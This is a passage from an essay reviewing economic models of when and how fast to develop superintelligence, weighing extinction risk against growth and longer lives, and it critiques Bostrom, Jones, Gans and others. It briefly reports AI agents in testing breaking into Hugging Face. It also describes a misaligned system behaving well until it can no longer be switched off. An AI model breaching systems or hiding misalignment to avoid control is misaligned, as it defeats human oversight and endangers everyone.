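| 2 | 1.57 | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.27 | 2.4 | 2% |

The row for γ = 1.5 uses the same formula with a value that Jones did not include. If the yearly risk is 2%, the answer in every row is never to start.

The results differ so much because wellbeing has a ceiling when γ is above 1. With γ = 2, wellbeing in this model is 7 − 1/c. It is 6 today and can never exceed 7, so even infinite wealth would raise it by only a sixth. People who already have most of the wellbeing that money can buy therefore have little reason to risk their lives for the rest. Log utility has no ceiling, so infinite wealth from AI would justify any risk short of certain death, which Jones finds unappealing. Even in the 40-year case, taking the risk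 raises expected wellbeing by only about 12%, from 6 to 6.7.

Most estimates put γ above 1, often around 1.5, but economists derive them from ordinary choices about saving, work and risk, which reveal little about how people would value a 55-fold rise in income. The ceiling may also rise over time. A king in 1700 could not buy antibiotics at any price, and someone with unlimited money in 2100 might buy things nobody can imagine today. If AI invents such things, a model with a fixed ceiling understates what people would gain.

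Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a much stricter conclusion. They calculate the highest chance of immediate extinction a social planner should accept if AI would otherwise raise growth from 1.75% to 30% a year. With γ = 1.5 and a 3% annual discount rate, the limit is 0.28% (misprinted once in their text as 0.0028%). With log utility, it is 45%.

The lower figure depends heavily on how Growiec and Prettner value life. Their tables imply that people today consume about 47,000 times what they need to survive. With γ = 1.5, people would already have more than 99% of the wellbeing that money could ever bring, and a year of life would be worth about 430 years' consumption. At $40,000 a year, that is $17 million for one year of life, more than American agencies assign to a whole life. If a year of life is instead worth six years' consumption, as in Jones's model,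 the same calculation gives a limit of about 16%. Growiec and Prettner are right that ceilings on wellbeing make people cautious, but the evidence on what people pay for safety doesn't support a limit below 1% in this case.

The model also implies that people will disagree about AI. With γ = 2 and a yearly risk of 2%, the average American would never run it. Someone who consumes a quarter as much would want to run it for about 12 years, at a total risk of 22%, because extra money would help her far more. But everyone on Earth would face the same risk, so one of them would have to accept the other's choice. In practice, the entrepreneurs who design AI may make the choice for both. Jones warns in *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from Stanford's economic policy institute, that these entrepreneurs may tolerate more risk than the average person.

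### Longer lives

AI might also cure diseases. In his second model, Jones compares using AI with never using it. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. AI brings faster growth, but there is a one-time chance at the start that it kills everyone. The table shows the highest risk of extinction a social planner should accept.

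| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, half the death rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

With γ = 2, going from 10% growth to infinite consumption raises the acceptable risk by about two percentage points, while halving the death rate raises it by 24. Extra years don't lose value the way extra dollars do. If someone faces a 1% yearly chance of dying and gives each later year 1% less weight, her future is worth 1/0.02, or 50 good years. If the death rate halves, it is worth 1/0.015, or about 67. She should accept up to a 25% chance of immediate death for that improvement alone. Bostrom builds his own model of when to launch superintelligence around life expectancy.

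This is the strongest economic argument for taking a large risk with AI, but it assumes the only choice is to launch now or never. If people could get the same cures ten years later at a much lower risk, they should compare launching today with launching then. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to wait until the risk can't fall any further. AI less capable than a superintelligence might also find some of the cures.

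Giving more weight to future generations can raise or lower the risk of extinction worth accepting. If AI only makes people richer, a planner who cares more about the future should accept less risk, because more is at stake. But if AI also halves the death rate, Jones finds that such a planner should accept a risk of up to 91%. Part of the reason is that births per person stay the same in the model, so the population grows half a percentage point faster forever. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births each year, doubling the length of life doubles the population, and the planner should accept a risk of at most 50%.

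harsimony (2024), in *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, a post on LessWrong, shows how much depends on the value of extra people. If AI doubles population growth from 1% to 2% a year, the acceptable risk is 52%. It falls to 8% in a version where each additional person adds less value than the one before. A planner who cares only about people already alive would ignore this benefit altogether.

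Jones also treats a 1% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 1% of the population. The expected number of deaths is 80 million in both cases. Many people think extinction is worse because nobody would be left to recover or to have children. If they are right, all of these limits should be lower.

### How much to spend on safety

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) later asked how much people should pay to make AI safer, assuming that somebody will build it. The paper begins with a comparison to Covid. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP to limit a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%, and many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least that large. Jones is cautious about the comparison because the pandemic was short and 4% may not have been the right amount to give up.

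The value of a statistical life gives a second estimate. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than America's annual GDP per person of about $85,000. Jones suggests that if the danger comes within 10 to 20 years, people might reasonably pay 5–10% of their income each year to remove it.

But spending may not remove the risk. Jones's baseline model assumes that AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone in ten years' time and that people care only about themselves. It also assumes that half of the risk can't be removed at any level of spending, and that spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the rest. Under these assumptions, optimal spending is 15.8% of GDP every year for the whole decade. Changing one assumption at a time gives results from 5.9%, if only a fifth of the risk is removable, to 29.5%, if people also care about one future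 generation. Jones then ran 10 million simulations with random assumptions, including risks between 0% and 2%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. It was at least 1% in about 65% of the simulations and zero in a third, because the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it.

These recommendations look too high for such small risks. By Jones's own calculation, eliminating all the removable risk in the baseline would be worth about 60% of one year's GDP. Spending 15.8% a year for ten years would cost nearly 160% and leave a third of that risk in place. The cause appears to be a mismatch of units in this March 2025 draft, which measures the value of a life in years of consumption but counts ten years of income as a single unit. If both are measured in years, the first dollar spent in the baseline buys only about 40 cents' worth of safety, so people who care only about themselves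 should spend nothing.

There is still a case for large spending if the risk is larger. With matching units, spending is worthwhile once the risk over the decade exceeds about 2.4%. The model then recommends spending about 8% of GDP a year for a risk of 5%, and about 16% for a risk of 10%. Risks of 5% and 10% were the median estimates AI researchers gave in the 2023 survey, though they were not asked about the next ten years alone. Caring about future generations would also justify spending on smaller risks. All of these results depend on how much the spending reduces the risk, which Jones had to guess.

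Believing in the danger might even make people less willing to pay to reduce it. As Growiec and Prettner (2025) note in *The Paradox of Doom*, people care less about the future if they might not live to see it. Parents have some reason to care about the years after their own death, because their children may still be alive, but extinction would kill the children too. If the risk of extinction is 1% a year, there is a 61% chance that anyone will be around to enjoy a benefit 50 years from now, and at 3% a year the chance falls to 22%. The more likely people think extinction is, the less reason they have to invest in the distant future, including in humanity's survival.

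Growiec and Prettner make an exception for measures that people believe will lower the risk itself, which is a large exception because safety spending is meant to do that. The paradox matters more when other dangers would remain. If something else had a 3% chance of killing everyone each year, making AI safe would give humanity only about 33 more years on average. Advocates of government funding for AI safety would therefore do better to show that a particular programme works than to make the future sound hopeless.

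### Whether going faster can be safer

In Jones's first model, the total risk depends on how far AI development goes, not how fast. Suppose society ran the AI at half speed, with 5% growth and a 0.5% risk each year. Reaching the same standard of living would take twice as long and carry the same total risk. Slowing down would gain nothing unless people used the time to make AI safer.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that faster growth can often lower the total risk of extinction. They consider technologies that create a danger every year they exist, such as the ability to engineer deadly viruses, until people develop something that reduces it, such as better vaccines. Faster growth shortens this dangerous period. Stopping partway through would be the worst choice, they argue, because the danger would continue. At a constant risk of 0.1% a year, humanity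 would have a 37% chance of surviving for 1,000 years and would almost certainly die out eventually.

Wealth can also make people safer, because richer people value their lives more and miss the money they spend on safety less. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore expect the yearly risk to rise at first, while people are too poor to give up much for safety, and to fall later. They call this an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the idea that pollution rises and then falls as countries develop. In their example, with γ = 1.5 and a present risk of about 0.1% a year, humanity has a 65% chance of surviving indefinitely. Jumping ten years ahead in technology would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

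Other dangers come from the act of developing something new, such as the first test of an atomic bomb. For these, the effect of speed depends on how much more dangerous each year becomes. Suppose a stage of AI development takes ten years at a risk of 1% a year, or roughly 10% in total. At twice the speed it takes five years:

- If the yearly risk stays at 1%, the total falls to about 5%.
- If the yearly risk doubles to 2%, the total stays at about 10%.
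- If the yearly risk quadruples to 4%, the total rises to nearly 20%.

Jones's model corresponds to the case where the yearly risk doubles. The yearly risk of losing control over a superintelligence could easily more than double. Much of the danger comes from training a new system that nobody fully understands, and a company that moves twice as fast has half as long to test each model and fix the problems it finds.

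Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that speed has an ambiguous effect on dangers of this kind. Their more optimistic results also assume that all technology speeds up together, including the technology that protects people, and that governments make sensible choices about safety. But a race to build AI might speed up only the dangerous technology, and governments may spend too little on safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that the world spent about $100 million in 2020 specifically on reducing existential risks, though they think the true figure was much higher.

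In a newer version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the safest rate of technological growth is typically above zero and may be high. This is a good argument against permanent stagnation, but a much weaker one against delaying a single dangerous technology while research on protection continues.

### What a pause could buy

A delay is worth more if AI gets safer in the meantime. Tom Houlden added this possibility to Jones's model in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. He also assumed that the economy would grow by 2% a year without AI. That alone makes AI less attractive, because switching it off no longer ends growth. With nearly log utility, the best length of time to run AI falls from 37 years to 15.

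Houlden then supposed that a six-month pause would lower the yearly risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%. Depending on the assumptions, the pause raised the value of the future by up to 3.3% or reduced it by around 0.4%. It helped only when money lost its value slowly and either the pause achieved the larger reduction or future generations counted for more. When Houlden let society choose the length of the pause, the best choice was often no pause, but in one case it was 13 years, which cut the yearly risk to 0.27%. In August 2025 he announced that an error in his code had affected these last results. The program had stopped at choices that were better than similar ones without checking whether very different ones were better still. The corrected code finds worthwhile pauses that the original had missed.

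Houlden assumed that the risk falls with time alone. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models the research needed to lower it. An AI company divides its computing power among serving customers, building more capable AI and researching safety. Every existing AI model poses some danger each month, and every step to a more capable one poses some too. Slowing down therefore adds months of danger from existing models, and it helps only if the company learns enough about safety in that time.

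In Gan's main scenario, based on the AI Futures Project's judgements, developing AI at full speed takes 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in a permanent loss of control. A regulator wants to keep the danger below a monthly limit of around 1% without delaying any advance by more than a year. The final model's danger would be about 57 times that limit, so safety research has to halve it almost six times. Each halving takes 2.9 months if the company uses all its computing power for safety.

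The company could do safety research first and then develop AI at the original pace. Its computing power quadruples every year, so after waiting a year it could match that pace with an eighth of its computers instead of half, and use the rest for safety. Gan calculates that such a plan could reduce the risk of catastrophe to 8%, but that customers would lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years.

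Both figures depend on how productive safety research is, and nobody has measured that. If the research were less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, the regulator would have to relax the limit on danger or the limit on delay.

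## What delay costs people alive today

Gan counts what customers lose while they wait for better AI, but some people would also die while they waited. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) bases the strongest recent case for speed on those deaths. About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from disease and old age. A superintelligence that worked as intended might cure the diseases and even ageing, so a delay could deprive many of those people of centuries of life. The paper surprised readers because Bostrom had done much to persuade people that AI might cause human extinction, and he still thinks it might.

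### Surgery for a fatal condition

Bostrom compares AI development to a dangerous operation on a patient with severe heart disease, who might die on the operating table but will die within months without the operation. He prefers this comparison to Russian roulette, which people who want to stop AI development often use. In reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he points out that everyone will also die if nobody builds it.

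His simplest model offers a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. If superintelligence cured ageing, people of every age might die at the rate of healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries, which is about 0.07% a year. They would then live for another 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years, on average. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone immediately, it raises life expectancy when

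(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the break-even risk would be 33%.

The calculation is person-affecting, meaning that it counts only people who are already alive. Bostrom warns that his analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". In the comments on the LessWrong version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he added that calling a 97% risk "acceptable" could be highly misleading. The figure means only that average life expectancy would rise, and a person can have good reasons to refuse a gamble that raises her life expectancy but will almost certainly kill her.

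### How long to wait for a safer launch

Delay can also make superintelligent AI safer, much as a heart patient can lower the risk of surgery by waiting for a better surgeon. Each year in Bostrom's next model, safety research lowers the risk from AI by a fixed percentage, while 2.5% of people die from ordinary causes.

Suppose the risk is 50% today and falls by a tenth each year. Waiting one year lowers it by 5 percentage points. In that year 2.5% of people die and miss their chance of a very long life, but half of them would have died in the launch anyway, so the loss is about 1.25 points. Waiting is clearly worthwhile. As the risk falls, each further year removes less of it, and after 9.4 years the gain and the loss are equal. The risk is then about 19%, and people should launch. In general, the risk at which they should launch is

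p* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and r is the rate at which research lowers the risk.

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when risk reaches | Wait if risk starts at 20% | at 50% | at 80% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 69% | none | none | 14 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
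| 90% | 1% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The longest waits make sense when the starting risk is high and safety research moves at a moderate pace. People gain little by waiting if research is slow, and should then accept a high risk, while fast research means they don't have to wait long.

Most of these waits are probably too short, because too many people die early in the model. A death rate of 2.5% would mean about 200 million deaths a year. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 a day comes to 62 million, or less than 0.8% of the population. People have 40 years left on average because most of them are fairly young and will die decades from now. With the real death rate, and a risk that falls by 10% a year, people should launch when the risk falls to about 7% instead of 19%. If the risk starts at 20%, they should wait about ten years instead of eight months. Bostrom uses the same 2.5% in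 his more elaborate models, so they are a better guide to whether each assumption makes the launch earlier or later than to the date itself.

### Discounting, better lives and diminishing returns

Bostrom then adds other considerations one at a time. This table shows how long it is best to wait if the risk falls by 10% a year. Each row includes the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Assumption added | Risk starts at 20% | at 50% | at 80% |
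| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety progress only | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| People give each later year 3% less weight | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Life after the launch is twice as good | none | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Extra years have diminishing value | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting future years of life reduces the benefit of a successful launch. At 3% a year, 1,400 years of life count as about 33 and 40 years count as about 18, so success less than doubles the value of a person's future instead of multiplying it by 35. In the choice between launching now and never launching, the break-even risk falls from 97% to 44%. The 97% figure should therefore be quoted with its assumption that a year of life in the year 3000 counts as much as next year.

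The better life after the launch would be, the earlier people should want to launch, up to a point. Even if that life were infinitely good, people facing a launch risk that was falling by 10% a year should wait until the risk reached about 34%, because they would want the best chance of living to see it. A large enough improvement also makes discounting favour an earlier launch instead of a later one, since impatient people want the better life sooner.

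Extra years may also be worth less to someone who already expects many. Few people would flip a coin to decide whether to double their remaining life or die at once. Bostrom uses estimates from health economics in which doubling a life makes it about 67% more valuable. Someone with those preferences would refuse the coin flip but accept a 40% chance of immediate death for a chance to double their remaining life. Many people would refuse that too, so the estimates may still overvalue extra years.

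### The old, the sick and the poor

The best launch date differs from person to person. A healthy 20-year-old has little reason to hurry for the next few years, because her death rate is already as low as the one Bostrom expects after a successful launch. By the formula above, an 80-year-old with a 10% chance of dying each year should accept a risk of 48% if the risk falls by 10% a year. People who are poor or in pain also lose less if the launch fails and gain more if it succeeds.

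Many philosophers and economists are prioritarians, who give extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off. Bostrom argues that prioritarians should favour an earlier launch. Although populations in poor countries are younger, he notes that people there have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries.

The conclusion changes if a full life is about 70 years and later years add little. The young would then have the most to lose from an early launch, and the best launch date would be considerably later. Bostrom rejects this view because he thinks people confuse old age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

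### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

The analysis so far has assumed that safety research progresses at a constant speed. Bostrom expects it to speed up once AGI exists, because researchers could then test the actual system and use it to help with their work. He expects progress to slow again once they have solved the easiest problems.

In one of Bostrom's scenarios, AGI is already available, and the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first three and a half months, 25% a year for the next year, and 5% a year after that. If the starting risk is 20% or 50%, the best pause is 1.3 years, which roughly halves the risk, to about 10% or 26%. In another scenario, AGI is five years away and research lowers the risk by only 5% a year until then. Bostrom calculates that if developers could skip those five years, they should do so and then pause for 1.3 years.

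He sums up this strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly to AGI and then slow down before they deploy it widely. If tests can show how dangerous the system is, developers should use the results to decide when to launch.

The burst of safety progress is plausible, but Bostrom chose the numbers for illustration. The model also assumes an AGI is harmless until it is launched. OpenAI's agents were still in testing when they broke into Hugging Face, and a more capable system might do far more damage from inside a laboratory. In the model, hurrying to AGI only forgoes a few years of slow safety progress, but it could also leave developers with a more dangerous system than a slower approach would. Finally, a developer has to be able to pause, and Bostrom observes that the leading one is only a few months ahead of its rivals, much less than 1.3 years.

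He also lists many ways in which a badly made pause could do harm:

- If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause when it would help.
- Development may move to less careful countries, or into military programmes that the rules exempt.
- Chips and algorithms may keep improving, so that AI advances explosively once the pause ends.
- Governments may build an oppressive system of surveillance to enforce the pause, or never lift it.

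He is most comfortable with a pause in which the leading company uses its lead to take extra precautions, because that pause ends when a competitor catches up. He worries more about government bans, especially ones that grow out of a general political movement against AI.

A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that much of this list describes pauses that fail, and that a real pause would also stop progress in chips and algorithms. That is true, but governments can't guarantee that a pause will succeed, so they have to consider how likely it is to fail. Most of the dangers are much smaller for short pauses than for indefinite ones. OpenAI's pause in September 2026 lasted eleven days and did not turn into a permanent ban.

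### Barnett on the distant future

In January 2026, shortly before Bostrom's paper appeared, Barnett argued that benefits to living people should decide how fast AI develops. He was answering Bostrom's own 2003 argument that humanity, if it survives, might spread through space and eventually number more than 10²³ people. With so many future lives at stake, Bostrom argued, even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction would be worth more than saving everyone alive today.

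Barnett replies that nobody reasons like this about anything else. Researchers can't agree on what a housing policy will do in 20 years, and no government would start a disastrous war because it was calculated to benefit people over the next billion years. He thinks people are right to ignore such calculations, because nobody can predict effects that far ahead. He adds that an AI that killed everyone could still colonise space, so the loss would be eight billion lives rather than 10²³. That last argument holds only if AI successors would be as valuable as human descendants.

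He would still accept a one-year delay that lowered the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but would reject a ten-year delay that lowered it by one. A year of delay leads to at most 62 million deaths, and lowering the risk by one percentage point saves 80 million lives on average. Each year of delay therefore has to lower the risk by about 0.8 points to save more people alive today than die because of it. That is less than a tenth of the risk if the risk is 10%, but most of it if the risk is 1%.

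Barnett's conclusion depends less on his dismissal of the distant future than on his beliefs that the risk is very low and that delay would hardly reduce it. Someone who shared his concern for living people but accepted the AI researchers' median estimates of 5% or 10% could reasonably support a delay of several years, if researchers used the time well.

Barnett's argument about prediction is also weaker for extinction than for housing. Nobody can predict what people will be doing in a thousand years, but we can predict that there will be no people if everyone dies. A commenter on his post similarly argued that an observer five million years ago could not have predicted much about humans, but might have guessed that they would come to dominate and that there would be fewer chimpanzees.

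Barnett also argues that aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthesia became safer because people used them and fixed the problems that arose. Another commenter, titotal, agreed that people adapt to a technology as it spreads, but said that adapting is harder when change is very quick. Barnett's argument relies on gradual experience, so it is an odd reason to accelerate AI development.

### What people want besides a long life

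Many readers rejected the standard by which Bostrom judges outcomes. Jan Kulveit wrote in the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that people also want to live in a world they understand, and want their children to have happy lives and the world to continue. Bostrom's calculation leaves out most of these wishes, though a heart patient can consider them when deciding about surgery.

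Bostrom agreed that people have these wishes. He said he was examining one part of a complicated moral question and would not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth. He argued that concern for children favours a later launch but concern for elderly parents favours an earlier one, so the two may roughly cancel out. He thought AI could help people understand the world. The wish for the world to continue would need a separate analysis, which he had put off.

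That last wish matters most. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, asked how politicians would react if everyone became infertile but lived happily until they died. He expected nearly all of them to call it a catastrophe, though nothing would be wrong on a view that counts only the welfare of living people. Bostrom replied that governments behave more as if they cared about current citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live. They spend much less on storing nuclear waste safely than on services for today's voters, and they leave debts to later generations. Both are probably right, since people can care much less about future generations than about themselves and still care a lot about whether those generations exist.

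Even a modest concern for the future delays the best date considerably. Another commenter reran Bostrom's timing model for people willing to give up 10% of their own life expectancy for the sake of future generations. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, purely selfish people would wait eight months and could expect to live 1,120 years. People willing to give up a tenth of that would wait 11 years, by which time the risk would be about 6%, and could still expect to live 1,008 years. If they gave up half, they would wait at least 28 years in every case in Bostrom's main table.

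Habryka also pointed out that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality. If one of them had tried and failed, nobody alive today would exist. A strict defender of the person-affecting view can answer that this would not have been bad for us, because people who never exist lose nothing. But that answer leads to a well-known difficulty, which Elliott explains in *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views*. Such views seem to permit parents to create a child with a barely good life instead of a different child with a wonderful one, since neither choice makes any particular child worse off. Some philosophers accept this result and others have modified the view to avoid it, so the difficulty doesn't settle the matter, but it does make the view a risky basis for an irreversible decision.

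In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström objects to the paper's likely influence as well as its assumptions. He accuses Bostrom of preparing a "motte-and-bailey", a tactic in which someone promotes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. Here the bold claim would be that the world should hurry, and the modest one that Bostrom was only working out what one moral view implies. Häggström says Bostrom is responsible for choosing to publish this analysis first and leave future generations for later. Kulveit had also predicted that people would quote the paper this way, and Bostrom admitted that this was plausible. Bostrom's warning about policy is clear, but the paper's opening comparison with surgery doesn't include it, and readers will remember the comparison more easily.

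Häggström also complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. He thinks AI companies should have the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone launches a superintelligence. Bostrom's answer to Kulveit applies here too, since people can study the consequences of a choice without deciding who should make it. That is a fair defence of the calculations but not of the comparison with surgery, because a surgeon needs the patient's permission and a failed operation kills only the patient.

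### Who would get the extra years

The case for speed also assumes that superintelligence would give people very long lives. Bostrom told a commenter that he had picked the 1,400-year figure somewhat arbitrarily. The exact number matters little if people discount the future, since at 3% a year even a billion years count as only 33. Whether ordinary people would get the treatment matters much more.

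Suppose only one person in ten gains a much longer life, and everyone else lives as long as now. Average life expectancy after a successful launch would be 176 years, and the break-even risk in the simplest model would still be 77%. But nine people out of ten would face that risk and gain nothing. The average doesn't show this, just as a loom can pass the Kaldor–Hicks test even if it ruins the weavers. Bostrom's argument about the sick and the poor therefore works only if they would still have a claim on what superintelligence produced. Some outcomes could also be worse than death. One commenter feared that a few powerful people would control the AI and keep everyone else in permanent servitude. Bostrom's models leave out this possibility.

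Superintelligence may not be the only way to live longer. Several commenters complained that Bostrom had not estimated the chance that ordinary medical research would slow ageing, or that cryonics (freezing bodies for later revival) would work. He replied that progress on either would be a good reason to wait longer, but that research on ageing has been slow and hardly anyone signs up for cryonics. He also suggested that AI short of superintelligence might speed up medical research. In the paper, Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that age-related decline will slow by 90% within five years. He writes that it might then make sense to launch superintelligence in 50 years, because most people alive today could expect to live that long.

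## When uncertainty favours slower adoption

Customers who can go back to their old pump lose little by trying a new one before they know how good it is. Uncertainty is a much better reason to delay when a mistake would be permanent and people could use the delay to find out whether adopting the technology would be one.

### A choice that nobody can undo

Suppose a government is deciding whether to let an AI system run the power grid. There is a 90% chance that the system is safe, in which case it is worth $10 billion a year for 20 years, or $200 billion. There is a 10% chance that it has a hidden flaw that will cost $500 billion. Once engineers have rebuilt the grid around the system, nobody can remove it.

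Installing the system today is worth 0.9 × 200 − 0.1 × 500, or $130 billion on average, so it passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. But suppose engineers could find any flaw by testing the system for a year. If it were safe, the country would lose one year's gain and collect $190 billion. If it were flawed, the government would cancel the project and lose nothing. Waiting is therefore worth 0.9 × 190, or $171 billion. The extra $41 billion is the option value of waiting, which is the value of keeping the choice open until more is known, minus the cost of the lost year.

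The advantage disappears if engineers can remove the system after all. If a flaw would cost only $20 billion before they disconnected it, installing the system today would be worth $178 billion, which is more than waiting is worth. It also disappears if the tests find nothing. The government would then give up a year's gain and run the same risk afterwards, which is $9 billion worse than installing the system today. In general, waiting a year pays when

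p × q × L > (1 − p) × G

Here p is the chance of a flaw, q is the chance that a year of tests would find it, L is the permanent loss and G is one year's gain. With the numbers above, waiting is worthwhile if the tests have more than an 18% chance of finding the flaw.

Waiting can do permanent harm too. If the system were meant to treat patients instead of running the grid, some people would die during the year of tests, and G would have to include their deaths. Bostrom's case for speed rests on such losses.

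### Waiting for news

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, applied this reasoning to an economy with many sectors, each using either an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, such as disinformation or cyberattacks, which they call a "disaster". In a disaster, every sector that uses the technology suffers damage, and some can't switch back. For example, schools might be unable to give up chatbots even after it became clear that pupils were learning less.

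In their numerical example, there is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, and if it is, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. People learn about the danger by waiting. Out of 100 such worlds, 20 are heading for a disaster, and after 20 years it has struck in about 13 of them. Of the other 87, about 7 are still heading for one, so people who have seen no disaster by then should lower their estimate from 20% to about 8%. After 40 years without a disaster, they should lower it to about 3%.

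A sector should switch to the new technology when

gain from one year's use > μ × λ × η × S

Here μ is the current chance that a disaster is coming, λ is the chance that it strikes this year if it is coming (5%), and η is the chance that the sector can't switch back (50%). S is society's total future loss if the sector is stuck. At the start, μλη is 0.5%, so a sector should switch only if S is less than 200 times the yearly gain.

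The damage in the example ranges from one to five times what a sector produces with the new technology. The old technology improves by 2% a year, people discount the future at 4%, and the new technology starts out no better than the old one. The formula then gives these dates:

| Yearly improvement of the new technology | First sectors switch | Half have switched | All have switched |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
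| 2.6% | year 18 | year 35 | year 43 |
| 3.8% | year 9 | year 48 | year 59 |

Adoption starts slowly and then speeds up. Each time the chance of a disaster halves, society can risk roughly twice as much damage for the same gain. The chance halves about every 14 years, so the damage worth risking grows exponentially, and the last sectors switch in quick succession.

In the table, the more productive technology starts to spread earlier, because it overtakes the old one sooner, but it takes 16 years longer to reach every sector. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it. At a 4% discount rate, a yearly loss that grows by 2.6% a year is worth about 71 times its first-year amount, and one that grows by 3.8% is worth 500 times. The loss from getting stuck with the more productive technology is therefore seven times as large, while delaying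 by a year never means losing more than a year's output.

This result is fragile, because 3.8% is very close to the discount rate. If people discount the future at 5% instead, the same formula implies that the faster technology reaches every sector after about 32 years and the slower one after about 36. The result also requires that a disaster would do more damage than the technology is worth. When the damage is smaller, Acemoglu and Lensman find that a faster-improving technology should be adopted faster. They add that if nobody knows how large the damage would be, even a small chance of large damage is a reason to wait longer.

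Companies would switch too early in this model because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing use of the technology, or keeping the most dangerous sectors closed to it until enough time has passed without a disaster. Companies in safer sectors could adopt it at any time.

This approach is reasonable for AI in schools or banks, but it applies poorly to superintelligence. The model requires growth below the discount rate, so it can't describe an economy growing by 15% a year. It also assumes that the technology keeps improving while society waits, and that it endangers only the sectors that use it. A loss of control would harm people in every sector, including sectors that had waited to adopt the technology.

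### News that comes only from use

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about the danger at the same rate regardless of how many sectors use the technology. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) calls this "lab learning" and contrasts it with learning by doing, in which people discover harms only by using the technology.

Gans's model has two periods. Suppose using AI everywhere gains 1 in each period but also does damage of 4 if AI is harmful. The second period counts for 90% as much as the first. If AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the share of the economy that uses it.

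Consider first an AI that people can abandon. If they could learn nothing, they should use it only when the chance of harm is below 25%. But suppose the chance is 35%. Using AI everywhere in the first period loses 0.4 on average, but it reveals whether AI is harmful. There is a 65% chance that it is harmless and people can go on using it, which is worth about 0.59 on average. They should therefore adopt it quickly in order to find out, and this remains true up to a 39% chance of harm. (The January 2024 manuscript has a sign error in the formula for this limit, which would put it at 61%.)

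If people can't abandon AI, the chance to learn by doing leads optimists to adopt less of it and pessimists to adopt more. With a 20% chance of harm, people who could learn nothing would adopt AI everywhere, but people who can learn should adopt it in about 69% of the economy and hold the rest back until they know more. With a 26% chance of harm, people who could learn nothing would not adopt it at all, but people who can learn should try it in about 47% of the economy.

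Gans and Acemoglu therefore give different advice largely because they disagree about whether people can discover the harm without using the technology. Whether they can depends on the technology. Drug companies find many side effects in trials. Gans points out that a new social media algorithm may look innocuous in a short test and still change how people behave once millions of them use it. The incidents of 2026 fall between these two cases. OpenAI discovered its agents' misbehaviour before releasing them, but it had to build and run them first. Delaying the release would not have prevented that discovery, but delaying development would have postponed it.

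Waiting and wider use could both fail to show whether a superintelligence is dangerous. Years without visible trouble are reassuring only if a dangerous technology is more likely than a safe one to cause such trouble. A misaligned system that behaved well until nobody could switch it off would produce the same quiet years as a safe one. Someone who began with a 20% estimate of the chance of danger should then still hold it after 40 years of waiting. Wider use would not help either, because the first clear sign of danger might be the loss of control.

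Gans mostly considers familiar harms, such as misinformation and lost jobs. In *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024), he finds that making companies liable for harm often works better than restricting them in advance. But liability requires a court that can still make the company pay after the harm occurs.

### A limit on speed

An AI company can learn both by expanding and by waiting, and *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models both kinds of learning. In the model, a company decides in each period how far to scale up a technology that nobody can scale back down. The company is more willing to take risks than society is, because it collects more of the gains or bears less of the harm. A regulator knows this, but doesn't know how willing the company is to take risks or what it has learned privately.

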